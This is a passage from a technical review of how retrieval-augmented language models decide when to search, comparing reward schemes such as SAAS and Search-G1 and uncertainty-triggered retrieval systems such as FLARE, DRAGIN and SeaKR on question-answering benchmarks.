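| 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |

The *Love Bites* question could belong in the second row, with one search for the band and one for its home town. If the model remembered in another attempt that the album is by Buzzcocks and needed to search only for the town, the minimum number of searches would be one, and the reward for three searches would drop to 0.90.

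The penalties for searching are small, but they determine the advantages when all the attempts are correct. Suppose a question needs no search, and the four attempts with the tool used zero, one, three and three searches. Their rewards are 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.85, and their advantages are +1.35, +0.58, −0.96 and −0.96. If one of the attempts with three searches had been wrong, the other would have had an advantage of +0.37, because correctness affects the reward more than the search penalties do. As in any method that scores whole attempts, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the reward does not show which of the three searches was unnecessary.

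This sorting avoids an error that an entropy reward can cause. If a model without the search tool consistently answers that Buzzcocks came from Manchester, its answers have almost no entropy but are all wrong. If it answers Bolton after searching, SAAS classes the question as needing search.

The sorting also changes as the model learns. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. When they sorted the questions only once, using the model as it was before training, a three-billion-parameter model reached 42.8% accuracy instead of 45.8%.

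In the first stage of training, the model learns from the F1 score alone. The penalties begin in the second stage, once its results on validation questions stop improving. Applying them from the start led to slightly fewer searches but reduced accuracy to 40.9%. Tang and colleagues also standardise the rewards separately for attempts with and without the search tool. An attempt that searched is therefore never compared with one that could not, and the model can learn to skip a search only if some of its attempts with the tool already do so. The first stage makes such attempts rare, which could have made skipping hard to learn, but the average number of searches still fell from about 2.0 to below 1.0 soon after the penalties began.

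The next table compares SAAS with GRPO trained with only the F1 score as its reward. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were correct. The last column is the share of questions answerable from memory on which the model searched anyway.

| Base model and reward | Correct answers | Searches per question | Searched without need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, F1 score only | 46.5% | 2.26 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 60.6% |
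| Qwen2.5-7B, F1 score only | 50.2% | 2.94 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, F1 score only | 53.6% | 2.21 | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B, SAAS | 52.8% | 1.25 | 47.5% |

SAAS removed between 43% and 67% of the searches. Tang and colleagues say that it does so without compromising accuracy, which is nearly true on average but not on harder questions. The seven-billion-parameter model did as well as before on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but its accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.6% on HotpotQA and from 49.2% to 45.9% on another multi-hop set. Some of the searches it gave up were probably useful, and it still searched on almost half of the questions it could have answered from memory.

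Rewarding each step separately does not guarantee fewer unnecessary searches. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) describes HiPRAG as rewarding individual steps, both with and without a search, to encourage the model to retrieve only when appropriate. In Tang and colleagues' tests, HiPRAG's seven-billion-parameter model searched on every question it could have answered from memory.

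### Reading the need for search from inside the model

*Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) addresses two remaining problems. Testing every training question without search requires many extra attempts, and the test does not show whether a model that searched used what it found. For example, a model might retrieve a page about Buzzcocks and then answer "Bolton" from memory.

Their method estimates both from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers compute while it processes text. Two small classifiers, called readouts, take these numbers as input:

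- The need readout uses the state at the end of the prompt, before any search. It estimates the probability b that the model could answer without searching.
- The evidence readout uses the state at the final answer. It estimates the probability d that the answer would change if the retrieved passages were deleted.

Cheng and colleagues train the readouts on the results of interventions. For a separate set of 300 questions, they have the model answer without retrieval and check whether the answer is right. They also take runs in which the model searched, delete the retrieved passages but keep its queries and reasoning, and have it answer again. They then use the readouts in place of these experiments when training the model.

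| Result of the run | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid format | −0.1 |
| Wrong answer | 0.05 |
| Correct without searching | 1 + 0.5 × b |
| Correct after searching | 1 + 0.6 × d × (1 − b), minus 0.02 if the model searched more than once |

Suppose the evidence readout is d = 0.8. If the model probably knows the answer, with b = 0.9, a correct answer earns 1.45 from memory and about 1.05 after one search. If b = 0.1, the two rewards are 1.05 and 1.43. Searching once earns more than answering from memory when b is below about 0.49. The penalty for three searches is no larger than for two, so it discourages the second search but not later ones.

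The readouts become less accurate as the model changes. On a multi-hop set, Cheng and colleagues measured how often each readout ranked a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. By step 150, readouts fitted at the start of training scored 0.48 and 0.50 for need on the two model sizes, and 0.59 and 0.61 for evidence. Refitted readouts scored 0.79 and 0.80 for need and 0.88 and 0.89 for evidence. The method therefore repeats the experiments and refits both readouts about every 25 updates.

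Each refit takes at most 1,800 extra answers, compared with 16,000 attempts in the same 25 updates. Answering every training question once without retrieval would take 3,200 extra answers, and repeating every searched attempt with its passages deleted could take 16,000. Refitting therefore needs fewer extra answers, but the program must also run each attempt through a stored copy of the model to obtain the hidden states.

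Accurate readouts improved the final model's answers only slightly. Without refitting, the three-billion-parameter model matched the reference answer on 35.7% of questions in the multi-hop set, down from 36.8% with refitting, and the number of searches rose from 2.81 to 3.23.

Cheng and colleagues compared Search-G1 with other methods under the same conditions. These are the results on Natural Questions, averaged over four training runs for each trained method.

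| Method | Correct, 3 billion | Searches, 3 billion | Correct, 7 billion | Searches, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no training | 25.0% | 2.22 | 35.2% | 2.17 |
| Search-R1 | 35.2% | 3.28 | 41.7% | 3.09 |
| SAAS | 42.8% | 2.12 | 48.6% | 2.05 |
| Search-G1 | 45.3% | 2.09 | 51.2% | 1.86 |

Search-G1 was clearly more accurate than Search-R1. It was also more accurate than the best competing method at each size, but by less than two points, and the confidence intervals for those differences include zero.

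The comparison with SAAS is poor evidence that Search-G1 searches less than SAAS does at its best. Tang and colleagues report about 0.7 searches per question for SAAS on the same dataset with base models of the same sizes, roughly a third of the number here. Cheng and colleagues adapted SAAS to their own training schedule, and their version searched almost as often as a model with no training.

To test the use of evidence, Cheng and colleagues altered a fact in the retrieved passages that supported the answer. Search-G1's three-billion-parameter model kept its original answer 3.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for Search-R1. Both models nearly always followed the passages, so there was little room for improvement. Adding the reward for using evidence raised the model's searches per question on the multi-hop set from 1.99 to 2.81, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 points.

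The deletion test has another weakness. If the model has already written "the page says Bolton" in its reasoning, it may give the same answer after the page is deleted, even though the answer came from the page. Cheng and colleagues checked for this by deleting the reasoning as well, and the results agreed with the original test in at least 93% of cases.

### Lucky guesses

All these methods treat a correct answer from memory as a sign of knowledge, but it may be a guess. Some HotpotQA questions have only two possible answers, such as whether *Instinct* and *Popular Mechanics* are both magazines. A model guessing at random on such a question has a 69% chance of being right in at least two of four attempts, so SAAS would usually classify the question as needing no search. If the model had a one-in-five chance of being right on each attempt, it would get at least two right 18% of the time.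 IKEA counts a question as easy after only one correct sample, so with four samples, random guessing would lead it to classify 94% of two-answer questions as easy.

Requiring more correct attempts without search does not always help. In tests by Tang and colleagues, accuracy was 43.1% when one correct attempt was required, 45.8% with two, 43.7% with three and 43.0% with four. A low threshold counts guesses as knowledge, while a high one fails to penalize searching on many questions the model knows. The differences may also partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

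The size of the penalty for searching matters more. If searching once gives the right answer 90% of the time, SAAS gives an average reward of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, compared with 0.5 for a random guess between two answers. The model therefore still has a reason to search even when the program has miscategorized the question. Under IKEA's larger penalty, the average rewards are 1.265 for the same search and 0.8 for the guess, so searching is still better, but a model that guesses correctly 80% of the time would do better not to search. Search-G1 handles guesses differently. It makes only one attempt per calibration question, but it trains its readout on many questions, so the readout could in principle give a value near 0.5 when the model is guessing.

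A lucky guess can also distort the penalty on questions that need search. SAAS uses the correct attempt with the fewest searches as its standard. If one attempt with access to the tool guesses the answer without searching, the minimum is zero and every search in the other attempts counts as excess.

More attempts would make these tests more reliable, but the tests already take a lot of compute. Half of SAAS's attempts run without the search tool, although these take less compute than the others and the model also learns from them. Every version also depends on known answers, so outdated reference answers cause errors, as they do with automatic labels and answer-likelihood rewards.

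## Does uncertainty show that a search is needed?

SAAS determines whether a model needed to search by comparing its answers without search to the known correct answers. An entropy reward skips this check and is based on the assumption that a model needs to search when it is uncertain. Several systems rely on the same assumption but don't train the model on an uncertainty reward. Instead, a program monitors the model's uncertainty and runs a search when that uncertainty crosses a threshold. These systems are useful for testing the assumption because no uncertainty reward has changed the signal being monitored.

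### Searching when uncertainty crosses a threshold

*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, an early system of this kind. The model drafts its next sentence without searching. If every token in the draft has a probability above a threshold, the program keeps the sentence. Otherwise it removes the improbable tokens, uses the rest as a search query, and has the model rewrite the sentence using the retrieved documents. In the paper's example, the model drafts a sentence that gets Joe Biden's university wrong, and removing the university's name keeps the error out of the query.

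Jiang and colleagues justify the threshold by citing earlier evidence that large models are well calibrated, so a low probability often indicates missing knowledge. With GPT-3.5, FLARE answered 51.0% of questions correctly on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 39.4% for a single search and 28.2% for no search. Much of the gain came from the choice of query. When the model searched before every sentence, it scored 39.0% using the previous sentence as the query and 48.8% using the drafted next sentence. The trigger helped by reducing the number of searches, since accuracy stopped rising once the model searched for about 60% of its sentences.

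One improbable token is enough to trigger FLARE, and a long sentence has many chances to contain one. If 3% of tokens fell below the threshold merely because several wordings would do, about 46% of 20-token sentences would trigger a search. Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, reduced such false alarms by scoring each token:

score = entropy × attention × content.

The entropy term is the entropy of the output distribution at that token. The attention term is the largest attention weight from any later token to this one, a measure of how much the following text depends on it. The content term is 0 for common words such as "the" and 1 for all others. Suppose a town's name and an adjective both have an entropy of 1.5, but the attention term is 0.4 for the town and 0.05 for the adjective. Multiplying the three terms gives scores of 0.6 and 0.075, so a threshold of 0.5 would trigger a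 search only for the town.

*SeaKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) measures uncertainty from hidden states instead of output probabilities. It samples 20 continuations, takes the model's hidden state at the end of each, and computes the determinant of the matrix of similarities between them. For two vectors of length one with similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², which is near 0 when the vectors almost coincide and 1 when they are perpendicular. A high value triggers a search. Answers that differ only in wording should have similar hidden states, so the method, like semantic entropy, is meant to avoid counting differences in wording as uncertainty.

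With a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, SeaKR answered 30.2% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions correctly, compared with 22.4% for DRAGIN and 14.3% for FLARE. SeaKR also uses uncertainty to choose among retrieved passages and ways of reasoning, and Yao and colleagues found that these choices contributed more than using uncertainty to decide when to search.

*L-RAG* (Voloshyn, 2026) describes a simpler system. Given a question about a Wikipedia paragraph, the model first sees only the paragraph's opening two sentences, which serve as a summary. The program averages the entropy over the first few tokens of the answer. If the average exceeds a threshold, the program retrieves three passages and the model starts again. Voloshyn tested the system on 500 questions using Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters.

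| What the model receives | Correct answers | Questions with a search |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 53.8% | 0% |
| Passages, every time | 77.8% | 100% |
| Summary and passages, every time | 79.8% | 100% |
| L-RAG, threshold 0.5 | 78.2% | 92% |
| L-RAG, threshold 1.0 | 76.0% | 74% |
| L-RAG, threshold 1.5 | 71.6% | 54% |

Voloshyn stresses that L-RAG at the lowest threshold matches the system that always retrieves passages. The third row is a fairer comparison because L-RAG also uses the summary. Compared with that row, L-RAG at the middle threshold loses 3.8 points of accuracy and avoids 26% of the searches. No baseline gives the model only the summary, but if the model could answer 65% of the questions correctly that way, skipping 26% of the searches at random would also have given the middle threshold's accuracy of 76.0%.

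The entropies of correct and wrong answers overlap heavily. The mean was 1.72 for correct answers and 2.20 for wrong ones, a gap of less than half a standard deviation. If both sets of values follow a bell curve, a random wrong answer has higher entropy than a random correct one only about 62% of the time.

### Thirty-five methods on six datasets

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared eight published retrieval systems with 27 general measures of uncertainty. The comparison used the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, a single search tool, and 500 questions from each of six datasets. For the general measures, the model first answered from memory. A small classifier trained on the uncertainty scores then determined whether the model would search once and answer again.

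The table averages the results over three single-fact and three multi-hop datasets. Its last five rows show the measures that Moskvoretskii and colleagues selected as best. SAR weights each token's entropy by its relevance to the meaning. Lexical similarity compares the wording of several sampled answers, and EigValLaplacian measures how much the sampled answers split into clusters. IRCoT searches after each reasoning step until it has an answer, and Rowen checks whether answers agree between English and Chinese.

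| Method | Single-fact: correct | Model calls | Searches | Multi-hop: correct | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 41.9% | 1.0 | 0 | 23.7% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always search once | 47.3% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 29.5% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| FLARE | 44.5% | 2.8 | 1.85 | 29.5% | 4.4 | 3.34 |
| DRAGIN | 48.1% | 4.3 | 2.15 | 34.0% | 5.7 | 2.88 |
| SeaKR | 44.3% | 14.6 | 1.00 | 31.3% | 11.5 | 2.20 |
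| IRCoT | 45.1% | 2.7 | 2.71 | 34.3% | 4.0 | 3.97 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 47.0% | 1.8 | 0.83 | 33.6% | 4.5 | 2.87 |
| Rowen | 44.9% | 29.1 | 7.16 | 30.1% | 35.6 | 8.35 |
| Maximum token entropy | 48.9% | 1.6 | 0.65 | 29.7% | 2.0 | 0.98 |
| Mean token entropy | 48.7% | 1.7 | 0.71 | 29.6% | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| SAR | 48.5% | 1.7 | 0.69 | 29.7% | 2.0 | 0.96 |
| Lexical similarity | 49.2% | 1.6 | 0.59 | 29.5% | 2.0 | 0.97 |
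| EigValLaplacian | 48.9% | 1.7 | 0.69 | 29.9% | 2.0 | 0.96 |

(The model calls for lexical similarity and EigValLaplacian appear to count the whole batch of sampled answers as one call, so their true cost is higher.)

On single-fact questions, the simple measures did slightly better than the elaborate systems, with far fewer searches and model calls. On each multi-hop set, the five simple measures triggered between 0.90 and 1.00 searches per question, and their accuracy was within half a point of always searching once. This is in effect the same as always searching, but with an extra model call, so the multi-hop results are not evidence that uncertainty identifies the questions that need a search.

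Using the classifiers to decide when to skip a search offered little benefit. When it answered from memory, the model was wrong on 68%, 71% and 89% of the questions in the three multi-hop sets, so a rule that always predicted an error would have been right that often. The classifiers based on the five measures were right only 68–69%, 72–73% and 89–90% of the time. The uncertainty scores did have an AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random correct one, of between 0.59 and 0.70, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But they were too weak to identify a large group of questions that the model could safely answer from memory.

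DRAGIN, IRCoT and Adaptive-RAG did better on multi-hop questions, probably because they can search several times rather than because they are better at detecting when a search is needed. DRAGIN's AUROC on the multi-hop sets was between 0.46 and 0.51, no better than guessing. SeaKR's AUROC was 0.77 and 0.78 on two of the single-fact sets but 0.37 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where its uncertainty was usually higher on questions the model could answer than on those it couldn't.

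TriviaQA is the best case for a threshold. With the five measures, the model searched on 22–30% of the questions and scored 64.0–65.0%, but even with the best measure it answered only seven more of the 500 questions correctly than it did by never searching. By Marina and colleagues' figures, ideal decisions about when to search would improve on the better of the two fixed policies, but the best measure for each of the six datasets achieved at most about a quarter of that improvement.

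The classifiers that Marina and colleagues trained on features such as page views do about as well as these measures, without an extra model call. Adding uncertainty scores to their 27 features did no better than the best combinations of features alone, so the two kinds of information seem to overlap. A threshold may largely be detecting that some kinds of question are hard for any model of that size.

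Uncertainty still contributed something. The five most useful features on TriviaQA were all measures of uncertainty, but on MuSiQue the type of question and the relevance of the retrieved text mattered more. Some features also require more than the question. The program must search before it can judge a text's relevance, and one group of features uses the model's own stated knowledge of each entity, collected in advance.

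### Errors that a search would correct

All these AUROC figures measure how well uncertainty predicts an error. But a decision to search depends on whether searching would correct the error, and a model that is wrong from memory may still be wrong after reading the results. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) measured this directly in *Know Before You Fetch*. They call a question a rescue if retrieval turns a wrong answer into a correct one, and a harm if it does the reverse.

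A perfect decision for each question would be correct whenever either policy is, so its accuracy equals

accuracy without search + rescue rate = accuracy with search + harm rate.

If the budget allows a search on every question, a perfect signal would beat the better fixed policy (always searching or never searching) by the smaller of the rescue and harm rates. With a small pool of relevant documents for each TriviaQA question, five passages rescued 33.7% of an eight-billion-parameter model's answers and harmed 3.7%, so a perfect signal would beat constant searching by only 3.7 points. With 3.5 million Wikipedia passages to search, the rates were 14.7% and 13.2%, so the possible gain over constant searching was 13.2 points.

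Dong and colleagues measured confidence as the log-probability per token of the answer the model gave from memory. Among questions whose outcome changed with the first passage, low confidence separated answers the passage corrected from those it made wrong with an AUROC of 0.63–0.74. For the step from one passage to five, the AUROC was 0.44–0.58. Confidence was therefore moderately useful for deciding whether to search, but poor for deciding how much to read. On TriviaQA with the large Wikipedia index, deciding by confidence gained 5.1 points over the best policy that ignored the question. With the small pools it gained almost nothing unless searches were scarce, so the value of the signal depends on the search tool as well as the model.

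### Confident errors

An uncertainty threshold cannot catch an error that the model repeats in every sample. In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, Julka (2026) counted such errors in systems that had already retrieved evidence. In one example, the retrieval system looks for the pharaoh honoured by a temple at Abydos but selects the neighbouring temple of Ramesses II. The model then answers "Ramesses II" in all five samples, although the correct answer is Seti I.

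Julka found that all five sampled answers agreed in 59% of the errors made with passage search and in 42% of those made with a graph of linked facts. These figures overstate how often a model is completely certain, because an answer with a probability of 0.9 appears in all five samples 59% of the time. The samples also shared the same retrieved evidence, which makes agreement more likely, so the figures are most relevant to the decision to search again. A program that searched again only when the answers disagreed would have stopped after the first bad search in about half of these cases.

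### Uncertainty that a search cannot remove

High uncertainty has the opposite problem, because it can come from the question and not from a gap in the model's knowledge. If Y is the answer and O is what a search would return, the entropy before the search splits into two parts:

H(Y) = [H(Y) − H(Y | O)] + H(Y | O).

The part in brackets is the expected information gain, and the last term is the uncertainty expected to remain after the search. Researchers call uncertainty due to missing knowledge epistemic and uncertainty inherent in the question aleatoric. The expected gain cannot exceed the entropy, but it can be small even when the entropy is high.

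Suppose a user asks for any member of Buzzcocks, and the model names four members equally often. The entropy is 1.39, higher than the 1.03 in the football example, even though every answer is correct. Grouping answers by meaning does not lower the entropy, because the four names mean different things.

In an older study, Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on ambiguous questions, such as where the Philadelphia Eagles play their home games, which could refer to a city, a sports complex or a stadium. The model scored 33.8% without searching and 40.0% with one search. A short hint about what was ambiguous raised the score to 40.1% without any search. Clarifying these questions therefore helped about as much as retrieving documents, and a search agent that could ask the user what they meant might have done better to ask than to search.

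Uncertainty about wording can also trigger needless searches. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' comparison on HotpotQA, FLARE searched 4.07 times per question and answered 37.2% correctly, while searching once for every question gave 41.0%. Many of FLARE's searches may have been needless, though poor queries could also explain the result. DRAGIN filters out common words, which prevents the most obvious needless searches, but it can also search too late because it relies on single tokens. *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG* (2025) gives examples in which DRAGIN writes several wrong tokens before searching, or never searches, and proposes following the trend in entropy across tokens instead.

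Some questions have no answer to find. A model asked who won a tournament that has not taken place should remain uncertain however many times it searches. A system that searches whenever uncertainty passes a single threshold would therefore keep searching. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a second threshold for a model that grades answers. If the model is still too uncertain after retrieval, it declines to judge. Retrieval raised the model's uncertainty on 14–29% of items across four datasets, mostly where the passages were only partly relevant or disagreed. The second threshold is a sensible way to handle such cases, but it applies only after the system has searched. Voloshyn's test avoided the problem by leaving out the unanswerable questions in its source dataset.

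### Facts that changed after training

When a fact has changed since training, a model may give the old answer with full confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), a study of confidence over time, notes that models are often poorly calibrated on questions unlike those they were trained on. The standard benchmarks cannot measure how often models confidently give outdated answers, which is a separate problem.

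The search tool in these benchmarks is often out of date too. SeaKR and DRAGIN used a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a version of the same collection with a model released in 2024. That model had probably learned more recent facts than its search tool could return. Such a test can count skipping the search as correct even when the answer is wrong today.

### Calibration and confidence stated in words

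FLARE's justification depends on calibration, which instruction tuning can change. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that asking an instruction-tuned model for its confidence can work better than reading its token probabilities. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares an instruction-tuned model with a fine-tuned one and warns that a sharpened confidence distribution does not capture degrees of uncertainty. A threshold needs those degrees because it cannot separate questions that all have the same score.

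Poorly calibrated confidence scores can still work with a search threshold, as long as they rank cases correctly. Dong and colleagues fitted a calibrator that made the scores far more accurate as probabilities without changing their order. The decisions to search were the same as before in all 50 combinations of setting and signal that they checked.

A reward is more sensitive because it uses the size of the change in uncertainty. Suppose post-training sharpens the football probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 without adding any knowledge. The order of the answers stays the same, but the entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.85, and so does the largest possible entropy reward for a search.

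Developers who use a commercial model often cannot see its token probabilities, so they have to ask the model to state its confidence. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) tested this approach in July 2026 with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 500 questions from each of six datasets. Each model gave a provisional answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence was below a threshold chosen in advance for that model, the program retrieved up to five passages and asked the model again.

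| Policy | F1 score | Passages per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0.401 | 0 |
| Always search | 0.467 | 4.97 |
| Search the same number of questions, chosen at random | 0.459 | 3.93 |
| Search when stated confidence is low | 0.483 | 3.95 |
| Best choice for each question, in hindsight | 0.523 | 3.97 |

Low stated confidence predicted, with an AUROC of 0.628, that a search would improve the answer. The confidence values were poor estimates of the probability of being correct. GPT-5.5's average confidence was 0.85, but only 36% of its answers matched the reference exactly. Exact matching rejects some correct answers, so it exaggerates this gap. The threshold for GPT-5.5 was 1.0, and the program searched on 98.5% of its questions, so this model's stated confidence had almost no effect on whether the program searched.

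The advantage over random choice is also less certain than it looks. With GPT-5.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the program searched on every question, as the "always search" policy did, yet its F1 score was 0.015 higher. The choice of when to search cannot explain that difference, which is almost as large as the average gain of 0.016 over always searching. It may come from the different prompts or random variation. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that their random control did not repeat the whole procedure. After correction for multiple tests, only three of the 18 comparisons with always searching were significant, and one of those favoured always searching.

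Training a model to state its confidence may help. According to *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), models trained this way outperformed FLARE and DRAGIN on five question sets while running far fewer searches.

### What an imperfect signal can save

One can accept most of these results and still argue that uncertainty is a useful signal. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) found that the accuracy of answers from memory fell steadily on both HotpotQA and Natural Questions as the program accepted answers with higher uncertainty. Grouping answers by meaning further improves the ranking of answers by uncertainty by removing uncertainty about wording, but it does not help with confident errors or questions with several valid answers.

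Ranking questions by confidence, even imperfectly, is most valuable when a system cannot search every time. *Know When You're Wrong* reports that searching on the least confident 25% of TriviaQA questions raised accuracy by 9.09 points, compared with 17.77 points for searching on all of them. Searching on a random 25% would be expected to raise it by about 4.4 points. Dong and colleagues likewise found that when the system was limited to an average of half a passage per question, choosing by confidence beat the best policy that ignored the question in all seven of their settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points.

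Combining signals may also help. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained a small network on hidden states, attention and output entropy to predict when the model would become uncertain, so a search could start early. Their system made 31% fewer searches per thousand tokens, with answer quality within 1% of ordinary retrieval. But they labelled the training examples by checking whether retrieval had improved the answer, so the network learned which searches were worth making from known answers, not from uncertainty alone.

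For training, the kind of error in a model's uncertainty matters as much as its size. Random errors, which make uncertainty too high on some questions and too low on others, will largely cancel out over thousands of questions, but errors that are always in the same direction will not. For example, a model that is always confident about outdated facts gets no reward for checking them, however many questions it is trained on.

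### A test of the assumption

The assumption can be tested by measuring how much each search helps and then checking whether uncertainty picks out the most helpful ones.

1. Have the model answer each question many times with the search tool and many times without it. The difference in accuracy is the benefit of searching on that question.
2. Choose a fixed share of the questions in three ways: by uncertainty, by features of the question, and at random. Compare the total benefit of the three choices.
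3. Report separate results for questions with several valid answers, questions whose answers have recently changed, and questions with no answer, using a search tool that is up to date and counting a correct refusal as a correct answer.
4. Repeat the test as the model trains on an uncertainty reward, since the training may change what its uncertainty means.

Suppose that, out of 100 questions, searching would rescue 30 answers and harm 10. Searching on a random half of the questions would gain 10 correct answers on average. If the most uncertain half contained 22 of the rescues and 3 of the harms, searching on that half would gain 19. But if a half chosen by features of the question gained 18, uncertainty would have little advantage over those features. Dong and colleagues and Sah and colleagues compared uncertainty with random choice, and Marina and colleagues compared it with question features,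 but none of them separated the groups in the third step. Using uncertainty in a reward would be justified only if it beat both alternatives at the same number of searches, including on questions where the model is confidently wrong.

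## Does a rise in confidence show that a search helped?

Uncertainty before a search is used as a sign that the model needs one. The entropy and answer-likelihood rewards also use the change in the model's probabilities after the search to measure how much the search helped. We can see what this change measures by considering one search with the model held fixed.

| What happens | Entropy | Probability of the correct answer | Did the search help? |
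|---|---|---|---|
| The page supplies the answer | Falls | Rises | Yes |
| The page misleads the model | Falls | Falls | No, it did harm |
| The page is irrelevant, but the model settles on one answer anyway | Falls | Rises or falls | No |
| The model already knew the answer | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | No |

Entropy falls in the first three cases, so it cannot distinguish them. The probability of the correct answer distinguishes the first two, but in the third, whether it rises depends on luck. Suppose a model gives Brazil a probability of 0.5, Portugal 0.3 and Argentina 0.2. An irrelevant page makes it choose one of them at random, with those probabilities, and raise that answer to 0.9, leaving 0.05 for each of the others. The entropy reward is about 0.64 whichever answer it chooses. If the correct answer is Brazil, the answer-likelihood reward is +0.59 half the time and −2.30 the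 other half, an average of −0.86. Over many questions, the answer-likelihood reward would discourage such searches, although it would still reward some of them.

### Documents that do not contain the answer

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a set of documents sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. Giving models retrieved documents reduced the share of questions they declined to answer, from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that any added text may make a model more confident. The drop alone is weak evidence for this, because many of the documents did contain the answer, and a model that finds the answer should stop declining. The stronger evidence is that all the models often gave wrong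 answers when the documents were insufficient.

Unanswerable questions give a cleaner test because no document can supply the answer. Xie and colleagues found that search made models worse at declining such questions, but most of the average drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate of correct refusals fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly.

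Irrelevant documents can also have the opposite effect. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave models ten passages that resembled the question but did not answer it. The models then refused many questions they could have answered from memory. When they did answer, they were strongly overconfident.

Zhou and colleagues measured confidence by how many of 16 sampled answers agreed, and calibration by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, so lower is better. On an English question set, a Llama model scored 0.127 without passages, 0.192 with ten irrelevant passages, and 0.026 with ten passages of which one supported the answer. They conclude that models are sensitive to whether the knowledge they need is available. The low score also has a simpler explanation, which is that a model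 that is nearly always confident and nearly always right scores close to zero even if it cannot tell good evidence from bad.

Refusals also complicate an entropy reward. If the program counts "I don't know" as an answer, a model that gives it in all twelve samples has an entropy of zero. The model would then get the highest possible reward for finding an irrelevant page that made it refuse.

The most controlled experiment is in *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It gave two eight-billion-parameter models a passage with the correct answer, either alone or with two other passages, and asked them to state their confidence as a percentage. Average confidence rose when the extra passages were irrelevant or merely on the same topic. Confidence also became a worse indicator of whether an answer was right. The extra passages contained no evidence, so the rise cannot reflect their usefulness.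 But the models read three passages instead of one, so the experiment does not show whether the rise came from what the passages contained or from the longer text.

### Documents that mislead

In the same experiment, Liu and colleagues added two passages that contradicted the correct one. The models' confidence stayed about the same, but their calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose by 31.6% for one model and 35.1% for the other. The models seem to have picked one side of the conflict and stated the confidence they would have had without it. A reader with no other way to check may reasonably believe two false passages over one true one, but a reward based on the model's confidence would still not reflect the conflict.

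Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, wrote five rules for how uncertainty should change when a model reads a document:

- If the model keeps its answer, uncertainty should fall when the document supports the answer, rise when the document contradicts it, and stay about the same when the document is unrelated.
- If the model changes its answer, uncertainty should fall when a wrong answer becomes right and rise when a right answer becomes wrong.

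No existing measure satisfied all five rules, and the measures broke three of them in most cases. When retrieval turned a right answer into a wrong one, uncertainty mostly fell. Soudani and colleagues assume that the documents are true, in which case the model has failed to read them properly. If a document is false, we can't expect any measure based only on the model's probabilities to follow the last rule, because believing a false document makes the model more certain, just as believing a true one does.

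The answer-likelihood reward avoids this problem by using the known answer. In one InfoReasoner example, the question was whether *Instinct* and *Popular Mechanics* are both magazines, the search found a song instead, and the reward was −0.915. Hu and colleagues say this reflects an increase in the model's uncertainty, but it only shows that the correct answer, "Yes", became less probable. If its probability fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the entropy of a yes-or-no belief fell from 0.69 to 0.50, because the model became more certain of the wrong answer. If it fell from 0.9 to 0.36, the entropy rose from 0.33 to 0.65.

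One of the three documents in this example correctly described *Popular Mechanics* as a magazine. The single negative score covers all three, so it penalises the search for returning that useful page as well as the misleading one.

### Searches the model did not need

When a model already knows the answer, small changes in probability have little to do with the quality of the search. Liang and colleagues give two examples from training IG-Search. In one, the model wrote that the capital of France is Paris, searched to verify it, and found a page that agreed. The gain over random documents was +0.13. In the other, the model searched for the year the Eiffel Tower was completed and found the right answer, 1889, but the gain was −0.24, apparently because the page also mentioned 1887, which took some probability away from 1889.

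IG-Search ignores gains between −0.5 and 0.5 for this reason. That range covered 36% of searches at step 50 of training and 28% at step 200, so the filter removes a large part of the signal. It may also remove some useful searches, such as the one that identifies the band in the *Love Bites* question.

A larger gain doesn't prove that the model used the page, either. The page may make the correct answer more probable while the model still answers from memory. Search-G1 addresses this problem separately with its evidence readout.

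### Good evidence and wrong answers

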